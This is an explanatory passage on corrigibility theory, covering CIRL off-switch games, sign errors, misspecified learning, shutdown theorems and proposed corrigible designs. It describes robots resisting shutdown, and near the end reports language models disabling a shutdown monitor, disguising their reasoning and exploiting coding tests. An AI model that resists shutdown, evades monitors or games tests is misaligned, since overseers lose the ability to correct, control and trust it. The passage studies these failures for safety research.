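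Russell and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about where the robot's learning would end. Russell says that a robot could become certain of something terrible only if its designer had given every better alternative a probability of zero. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule anybody can now state would end with an average so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky's position makes sense if a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected, and that Russell's does otherwise.

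They also differ on how much a small error matters. Russell considers a prior that excludes the true preferences but includes a substitute 0.1% different, meaning that a robot maximising the substitute would give people at least 99.9% of the value. He thinks this would probably be far better than what people achieve unaided. This definition makes the error small by assumption, and leaves open whether a learner that fits human behaviour closely would also be close in this sense.

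How much harm a robot does by leaving out something a person values depends on how the things she values combine. Suppose she values 1,000 goods equally, and a robot whose model omits one of them divides a fixed budget evenly among the other 999. If her utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, she gets 99.95% of the best possible result, because the other goods can almost entirely replace the missing one. If her utility is the product of the amounts, she gets nothing, because the missing good makes the product zero. In the second case, the robot would need a much more complete model before she could safely stop correcting it.

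No experiment has settled these questions. Expected utility theory implies that a fully updated robot gains nothing by deferring, but the claim that the robot would be badly wrong is a forecast about priors nobody has yet written.

### A sign error that no order can correct

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a single sign error can make a robot impossible to correct. His model extends the game in which Milli and colleagues studied obedience to a person's recommendations. Only the person knows the parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot chooses between a safe action, always worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. With probability 0.1, independently of θ, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that this error is possible.

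| θ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

Under the faulty formula, the risky action scores higher for either value of θ, so the robot takes it whatever she recommends. In 5% of cases the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value can't be positive. Even if she communicates θ perfectly to every robot with the right formula, the expected value is −1.05.

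Her recommendations don't help because of how the robot models her. Carey's robot assumes that she recommends the best action except for a random slip in fewer than one case in a hundred. According to the faulty formula, the risky action is best whether θ is 0 or 1, so the robot expects her to recommend it. When she recommends the safe action instead, the robot can only treat this as a slip. Slips are equally likely for both values of θ, so the robot's belief about θ stays at one half, however many times she repeats the recommendation.

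Carey then adds an off switch, which the human can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. The faulty robot ignores it, because under its formula continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. If a programmer has hard-coded the robot to obey the switch, the human can always recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This gives 1 with the correct formula and 0 with the faulty one, an average of 0.9. If she makes an exception whenever θ is 0, recommending the risky action and letting it go ahead, the average rises to 1.45. But if a faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it does so, and the loss of 50 returns.

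Even a small doubt about the formula would have made a large difference. Suppose the robot with the faulty formula thinks there is a 1% chance that the formula has a sign error, and puts the chance of a slip at exactly 1%. A recommendation to play safe would then be a rare slip if the formula is right, but would be expected in about half of all cases if it is wrong. One such recommendation raises the probability of a sign error from 1% to about 50% and lowers the expected value of the risky action from about 27 to −11, so the robot plays safe. With a prior of 0.1%, it would need two recommendations. With a prior of zero, as in Carey's game, it would not play safe however many recommendations it received.

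The theorems that favour learning robots do not cover Carey's case, because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. He argues that a robot would need, to be safe in this way, to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, each of which could contain an error. But Carey chose the game's payoffs and 10% error rate himself, so the game proves that such failures are possible but does not measure how common they would be.

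### The nearest available answer

Carey's robot did not change its belief about θ. More often, a robot with a misspecified model learns and becomes confident of something false. Bayes' rule divides probability among the models the robot considers. If none of them is true, the posterior generally concentrates on the model that gives the data the highest average log-probability as independent observations accumulate. This is the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

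Suppose a robot clears one box a week for the owner of the papers and asks her each time. Half the boxes contain old bills, which she is glad to lose, and half contain letters, which she always keeps. The robot's model ignores the contents. It considers two possibilities: she wants the space and approves 80% of clearances, or she treasures her papers and approves 10%. It starts with even odds. Each pair of one approval and one refusal multiplies the odds that she wants the space by

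(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 16/9.

After ten approvals and ten refusals, the robot puts the odds that she wants the space at about 315 to 1, a probability of 99.7%, and interprets her refusals as mistakes.

Clearing a box scores +10 if she wants it cleared and −10 if she doesn't. The robot now estimates that clearing the next box is worth about 9.9 and asking first about 8, so it stops asking. The true averages are 0 for clearing every box and 5 for asking. She is worse off than when the robot began, even though it now has almost no uncertainty left.

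The nearest model can also lead to a different kind of error. If the two possibilities had predicted approval rates of 90% and 20%, the same answers would have produced the same odds in favour of her treasuring her papers, and the robot would have kept all the bills, even though nothing about the owner had changed. The robot settles on the model that best fits her answers, regardless of what that model will lead it to do.

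A robot could notice that something was wrong, because if she really approved 80% of clearances, exactly ten approvals in 20 would occur about once in 500 times. But Bayes' rule only compares the models on the list with one another, so the robot needs a separate test to find out that all of them fit badly. Milli and colleagues propose such a test, which checks for missing features. Carey's counterexample is a robot that gives a good action and a bad action the same name. The person always chooses the good action, so the robot predicts her perfectly and passes the test. When it then acts on its own, it always performs the bad action, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

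In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a contributor to the post connects this problem with fully updated deference. Suppose a robot is convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream, and she asks for chocolate. The robot may decide that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes, and serve vanilla. If it were still unsure, her request could change its belief. The contributor thinks the loss of deference may be acceptable in a robot that has learned her preferences perfectly, but that it becomes dangerous when combined with misspecification.

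Another commenter similarly distinguishes misspecification from irrationality. A person can be irrational without misleading the robot if the robot knows exactly how her mistakes arise, but the robot goes wrong if its model of those mistakes is wrong. The post's defenders reply that misspecified models of people are indeed a severe problem, and they doubt that anyone can eliminate it without simulating human minds.

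### Errors that a controller's own actions hide

A learner can also settle on the wrong answer even when the right one is among the candidates it considers. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the present state, the controller's action and an unknown parameter. The parameter has finitely many possible values, and the designer has fixed a control law for each one. At every step the controller finds the value that makes the data so far most probable and applies that value's control law.

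Borkar and Varaiya showed that the estimate converges, but not necessarily to the true value. It converges to a value whose predictions are correct for the control law the controller is using. The predictions might be wrong under other control laws, but the controller never applies those laws, so it gets no data that would reveal any errors.

For example, a machine might have two settings, A, which works 60% of the time, and B, which works 80% of the time. The controller considers the correct model and a wrong one, in which A still works 60% of the time but B works only 40%. It tries B first. There is a 20% chance that this attempt fails. If it does, the controller adopts the wrong model, under which failure was three times as likely, and switches to A. Both models predict that A works 60% of the time, so the results from A never give the controller a reason to return to B. It loses 20 successes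 per hundred attempts, on average, for as long as it runs. A dual controller with a long enough future would try B again.

This controller acts at full strength and collects data at every step, unlike one in turn-off, but the data cannot distinguish the two models.

Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, describe the same problem for a linear plant whose next state is Ax + Bu plus noise. If the controller always applies the feedback u = Kx, it can learn only A + BK from the data. Many pairs of A and B give the same A + BK, and the best feedback for one pair may be poor for another. As the controller's estimate and feedback settle, it stops exploring.

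Mete and colleagues explain that the model such a controller settles on may overestimate the lowest cost achievable on the true plant, but never underestimates it. In the example with two settings, the wrong model puts the best possible success rate at 60%, when it is really 80%. A controller that wrongly believed B worked 95% of the time would choose B, see it fail more often than expected and revise its belief. But a controller that is too pessimistic about a setting avoids it, and so doesn't see the evidence that would correct the error.

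The robot in the off-switch game lacks even this protection, because it doesn't see how much its plan was worth to the person. If it throws out papers that she treasured, it gets no signal in the model that anything went wrong. Its only evidence about U is her decision, and she makes no decision when it acts alone. Too much optimism about a plan can therefore last as long as too much pessimism. In practice a person would protest, but that helps only if the robot's model treats the protest as evidence, and in Carey's game the robot's model didn't treat the person's recommendations that way.

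Errors also become permanent more often than the robot expects if it overestimates her reliability. Suppose it faces the same plan every day, worth either +1 or −1, and at first considers both equally likely. It believes that each of her answers is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It asks until the numbers of approvals and refusals differ by two. At that point it is 98.8% sure and decides alone from then on. If she is as reliable as it believes, it will permanently adopt 1.2% of harmful plans. If her answers are right only 60% of the time, it will permanently adopt 31% of them, and it will still be 98.8% sure of each one. If it had kept asking, her later answers would have contradicted its conclusion often enough to show that she was less reliable than it assumed.

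## Keeping a reason to defer

Control engineers have several ways to keep a controller learning about a plant that changes. Each has a counterpart for a robot that learns what a person wants. Some would keep the robot deferring, so that it went on leaving decisions to her. Others would only keep it curious, and it would go on gathering evidence about her while making the decisions itself. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

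### Forgetting old evidence

A learner that weighs all its observations equally responds less and less to new ones. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1, which shrinks the weight of old data at every step. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss, in *Dual adaptive model predictive control*, include one in their formula for the learner's information, which is the inverse of its variance. For a single quantity that the learner measures directly with noise variance r, the formula reduces to

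new information = λ × (old information) + 1/r.

If λ is 1, the information grows without limit and the variance shrinks to zero. If λ is 0.9, the information levels off at 10/r, as though the learner remembered only its last ten measurements, and the variance settles at r/10. Engineers can also occasionally reset the variance to a high value, or set a minimum for it.

Forgetting is risky when no useful data arrive. With a forgetting factor λ of 0.9, twenty periods without data leave the learner with 12% of its information and about eight times its former variance, so it overreacts to the next measurement, including its noise. Heirung and colleagues list bursting, a sudden spell of erratic behaviour, among the problems that uninformative data can cause.

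Forgetting makes an assisting robot more uncertain about the person, which restores some of its incentive to defer. With fixed preferences, a mean of 1 and a penalty of 0.01 for asking, the robot in the earlier example stopped asking after eight observations. If its standard deviation went back to 1 every twenty periods, it would ask in the first eight periods of each twenty and act alone in the other twelve. If the standard deviation never fell below 0.6 and the mean stayed at 1, it would ask in every period.

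However, a robot that understood how it worked would see that a reset destroys useful evidence. By Good's theorem, it would expect to serve her better by keeping a copy of what it knew. Resets preserve deference only while the robot can't get around them, and designers already face the same problem with the off switch.

### Preferences that drift

The robot has no reason to resist if it believes that her preferences really change, because old evidence is then out of date. Suppose that the value she places on a plan takes a random step with variance 0.1 after each period, and that each observation still has noise variance 4. Let P be the variance of the robot's belief just before a decision. The next observation reduces it to 4P/(P + 4), and the drift then adds 0.1. The variance levels off when

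P = 4P/(P + 4) + 0.1,

which gives P ≈ 0.68 and a standard deviation of about 0.83. If the mean stays at 1, the plan always has about an 11% chance of being harmful, and Δ settles near 0.046. A robot with an asking cost of 0.01 therefore keeps asking, however long it has watched her. In the long run, a forgetting factor of about 0.85 has the same effect. The drift also has to be fast enough. If its variance were below about 0.026 per period, the robot would eventually stop asking.

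Even with the faster drift, Δ falls as the mean moves away from zero. The robot stops asking at a mean of about 1.5, and at a mean of 2, Δ is only about 0.002. Holding the mean at 1 hides this effect, because a value that drifts at random tends to move far from zero. After 100 periods, there is about a 35% chance that the robot's estimate would be close enough to zero for it to ask about this plan. The robot would ask more often if her preferences kept returning to a level at which she was nearly indifferent to the plan.

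The drift must also be real. If her preferences are fixed but the robot believes they drift, its estimate keeps shifting in response to noise, with a typical error of about 0.56 however much it observes. A robot that knew they were fixed could reduce its error almost to zero. If the robot could learn the rate of drift from her behaviour, it would find that the rate was zero and stop asking.

Assuming that preferences drift also doesn't correct a misspecified model. If the earlier robot, whose model ignored what was in the owner's boxes, made this assumption, it would interpret each refusal as a change in her preferences. It would probably ask more often, which would help her, but it would never learn why she refused.

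### Inputs that keep informing

A learner that forgets needs a steady supply of new evidence. Engineers express this requirement as persistent excitation. Let φ(k) be the list of known quantities that multiply the unknown parameters at step k. The input is persistently exciting if there are a window length m and a positive number κ such that, for every starting time t,

φ(t+1)φ(t+1)ᵀ + … + φ(t+m)φ(t+m)ᵀ ≥ κI,

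where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that every combination of the parameters affects the data by at least a fixed amount in every window.

For the plant y = bu + c + noise, with both b and c unknown, φ is the pair (u, 1). A constant input of 1 reveals only the sum b + c, so it isn't persistently exciting however long it lasts, but an input that alternates between 1 and 2 is persistently exciting. If b is the only unknown and is constant, an input that fades like 1/√k is enough to identify b eventually. That input is not persistently exciting, though, and it would not be enough to track b if b drifted.

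Optimal control does not necessarily provide persistent excitation. The controller that Heirung and colleagues designed includes future variances in its predicted cost, so probing can lower that cost. This benefit disappears as the variances approach zero, and in their simulation the probing faded as the estimates became accurate. They object to describing probing and control as competing goals, because the two are inseparable in an optimal input. They also say that adding a test signal to an otherwise optimal input does not generally give optimal performance.

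Engineers may still want to guarantee some learning. Ritschel describes a minimum input size, which does not prevent turn-off but disturbs the plant when turn-off occurs. The controller can also add a test signal, such as one that switches irregularly between two levels, or choose inputs that keep the variance below a limit.

In the earlier example of turn-off, once the variance had levelled off at about 3.1, the cautious controller's expected squared error was about 1.93 per period. If every input had to reduce the variance by at least a third, the variance would settle at 0.6 and the expected squared error would fall to about 1.80. Forced learning helps here because there is always more to learn. If the gain is constant and already known to be 1, a test signal of ±0.5 only adds 0.25 to the squared error in every period.

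For an assisting robot, persistent excitation would mean observing the person in situations that keep revealing everything relevant about her preferences. Questions about old papers would not be enough, since they reveal little about how warm she likes her house. A limit on the variance of the robot's estimates would force it to keep learning, but it could meet that limit by reading her messages, without deferring to her. Test questions would also keep it learning, but they would give it no reason to defer if it could ask them and then do as it liked.

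A test preserves some deference if it lets the person decide. Suppose a designer makes the robot propose one plan in twenty, chosen at random, and wait for the person's answer. In the earlier case, the robot rated each of 1,000 plans 95% likely to be good, and the person judged correctly nine times in ten. These spot checks would let her decide on 50 plans and reduce the expected total by 2.5 units. She would refuse about seven of the 50 if the robot's ratings were accurate, but about 17 if only 70% of the plans were good. Anyone who read the record could then see that the robot was overconfident. But she would have no say over the other 950 plans, and by its own calculation the robot would do better to skip the checks.

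### Paying for information

A designer can also reward information directly in the cost function. Besides the rewards discussed earlier, Ritschel lists one for the squared prediction error, which favors inputs whose results are hard to predict. For the plant y = bu + noise, with noise variance 1 and prior variance p for b, the expected squared error is 1 + pu². This equals the ratio of the variance of b before the measurement to its variance afterward, so on average a reward for the squared error is the same as a reward for that ratio.

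An assisting robot could receive a bonus for each bit of information it gets from the person's answer. Suppose again that she is right nine times in ten and that the plan is worth +1 or −1. The table gives the bonus that would make deferring as attractive as acting alone.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Information in her answer (bits) | Loss from deferring | Bonus needed per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
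| 0.95 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.090 | 3.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0025 | 0.099 | 39 |

The bonus needed to preserve deference grows without limit as the robot becomes certain. The bonus also gives the robot no reason to yield, because the robot learns just as much, and earns the same bonus, if it hears the human's refusal and goes ahead anyway. The bonus therefore preserves deference only where the robot can't ask without yielding to the answer, as in the off-switch game.

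### What extra uncertainty costs

A simpler idea is to make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this in a model where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, and the robot receives a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. To keep the robot uncertain, the designer can program it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

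The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. More uncertainty than that increased Δ, the robot's incentive to defer, but reduced the value it produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that incentives for oversight are probably harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

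A veto does not prevent the loss. For example, a robot can propose one of two plans to a rational person. Its prior belief gives plan A a mean of 1 and plan B a mean of 0, both with variance 1. It then receives signals of 0 for A and 2 for B, each with noise variance 1. The correct posterior means are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the robot should propose B, which is worth about 1.03 with her veto. If the designer has told it that the noise variance is 9, its posterior means are 0.9 and 0.2, and it proposes A, which is actually worth only about 0.60 with her veto. Its incentive to defer has risen from 0.025 to 0.087, but she can only accept or refuse A because the robot never tells her about B.

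### Why shutdown is hard to build in

Some researchers have instead looked for designs in which the robot accepts correction whatever it believes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that help explain why this is difficult.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what will happen when nobody presses the button, and try to cause the press if it prefers what will happen when somebody does. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, wants better chances of what it prefers, and does not mind tampering as such.

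The second theorem implies that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to discovering fewer. It might discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences are transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs.

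The third theorem shows that patience makes matters worse. Patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also give up more to control the shutdown button. For example, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 in the next period would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer must be sure that the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike tampering can provide real assurance, because it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

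### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot a direct preference for waiting and makes it strong enough to outweigh any gain from the task. The robot adds up five scores, whose weights decrease in this order:

1. deference, which is +1 if it waits for the person's decision and −1 if it acts or switches itself off;
2. access to the switch, with a penalty for any change in whether the switch is expected to work;
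3. truthfulness, which is +1 if everything it tells her is true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, with a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved;
5. usefulness, the ordinary value of the task, which must lie between −B and B.

The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain in usefulness can make up for a loss on the safety scores. In the example of the papers, B is 10. If the impact penalty is either 0 or 1, the weights 200, 110, 100, 50 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The robot then loses 400 points on deference if it acts without permission, while the papers can make a difference of at most 20 points, so it waits even if it is certain that she wants the space.

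Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy puts waiting whenever possible, telling the truth and having as little impact as possible ahead of being useful. This holds regardless of what each side can see or how often the person errs, so the robot defers even when it should not. A car built this way would offer the toddler an off switch if it needed the toddler's approval. With the 1,000 plans above, always waiting would be worth 50 units less than acting alone.

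The design also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives the example of a person who approves every proposal, including a plan worth −2 when shutdown is worth −1. The robot's expected usefulness is at least zero if shutdown does no harm on average and the person stops every plan she expects to be worse than shutdown. So the design relies on her vigilance, whereas the robot in the off-switch game takes account of her mistakes.

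A second theorem allows for errors in the robot's planning and in its learned scores. Its upper limit on the probability of failure is proportional to those errors. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorem assumes that the total score is nearly right in every situation. This assumption rules out the problem Thornley worries about, unfamiliar kinds of tampering, but the theorem doesn't show how training could make the scores that accurate. The weights also multiply the errors. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the deference score changes the total by 2, and the theorem then guarantees only that the probability of failure is below 39%.

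The guarantee is weaker over many rounds, because the robot might accept a loss on deference now to gain later rewards. The safety margins must outweigh everything the robot could gain later. Nayebi writes that suitable weights can ensure this if the discount factor γ is below 1/3 in the best case, and that designers must otherwise cap the rewards. However, γ appears to need to be below 1/9, so the robot would have to care very little about the future. This is because the smallest margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, but the margin is at most the fourth weight and the sum is more than four times that weight. The theorem's guarantee of net benefit over many rounds also covers almost no cases, because it requires the task to yield its maximum value in every round.

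Nayebi's 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a penalty for the robot if it changes its own scores and weights or gets a person to change them. Nayebi cautions that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Acting as if updates could be refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify almost any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and changes to its goal. In Hudson's main example, an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button on a longer route disables the request. The agent takes the longer route and presses the button if designers penalise it for refusing to shut down, and it tries to trigger requests if they reward it for accepting.

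Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent requests. The method then rewards each action with the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and ignores later rewards, so it gains nothing by staying in operation.

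In the table, reaching the target is worth 10, the tile triggers a request half the time, the detour costs 1 and the bonus is 0.1. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
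| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the agent's best policy is to go straight to the target and shut down if asked. Thornley warned that an impatient agent would be less useful, but this agent still plans well because its immediate reward includes the long-run value of each action.

Hudson proves that the new goal makes the agent accept updates and that, until the first request, the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on the goal behind it. The agent still has no reason to avoid tampering that takes no effort, so designers must make sure that blocking a request always takes some. An extension covers agents that the first agent creates, but it assumes that designers know which actions would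 create agents that resist correction.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, with coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases, so the transformed goal did not make them more honest about the task. None of the three prompts simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so the experiment does not show that the transformation works better than a plain instruction. Hudson expects that using the transformation in training would have a more robust effect.

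An agent of this kind accepts correction but does not defer in the sense used here. It carries out its plan without proposing it first, so a person has to notice the danger and send a request in time. The agent also learns nothing from the request about what she wants. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage could occur before anyone intervenes, and that whoever controls the channel for updates could use it to serve narrow private interests.

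Both designs could protect people from a robot that is certain and wrong about the task. In Carey's example, a sign error in the reward formula made the robot ignore every recommendation. If the same error affected only the usefulness score in Nayebi's design, the robot would still wait, and the person could stop the risky action. In Hudson's design, the agent would still accept a shutdown request. But a sign error in the deference score would make Nayebi's robot avoid asking, and a sign error in the bonus would make Hudson's agent refuse every request. Designers would no longer need to get all of a person's preferences right, but they would still need to get these few terms right and make sure the robot had learned them correctly.
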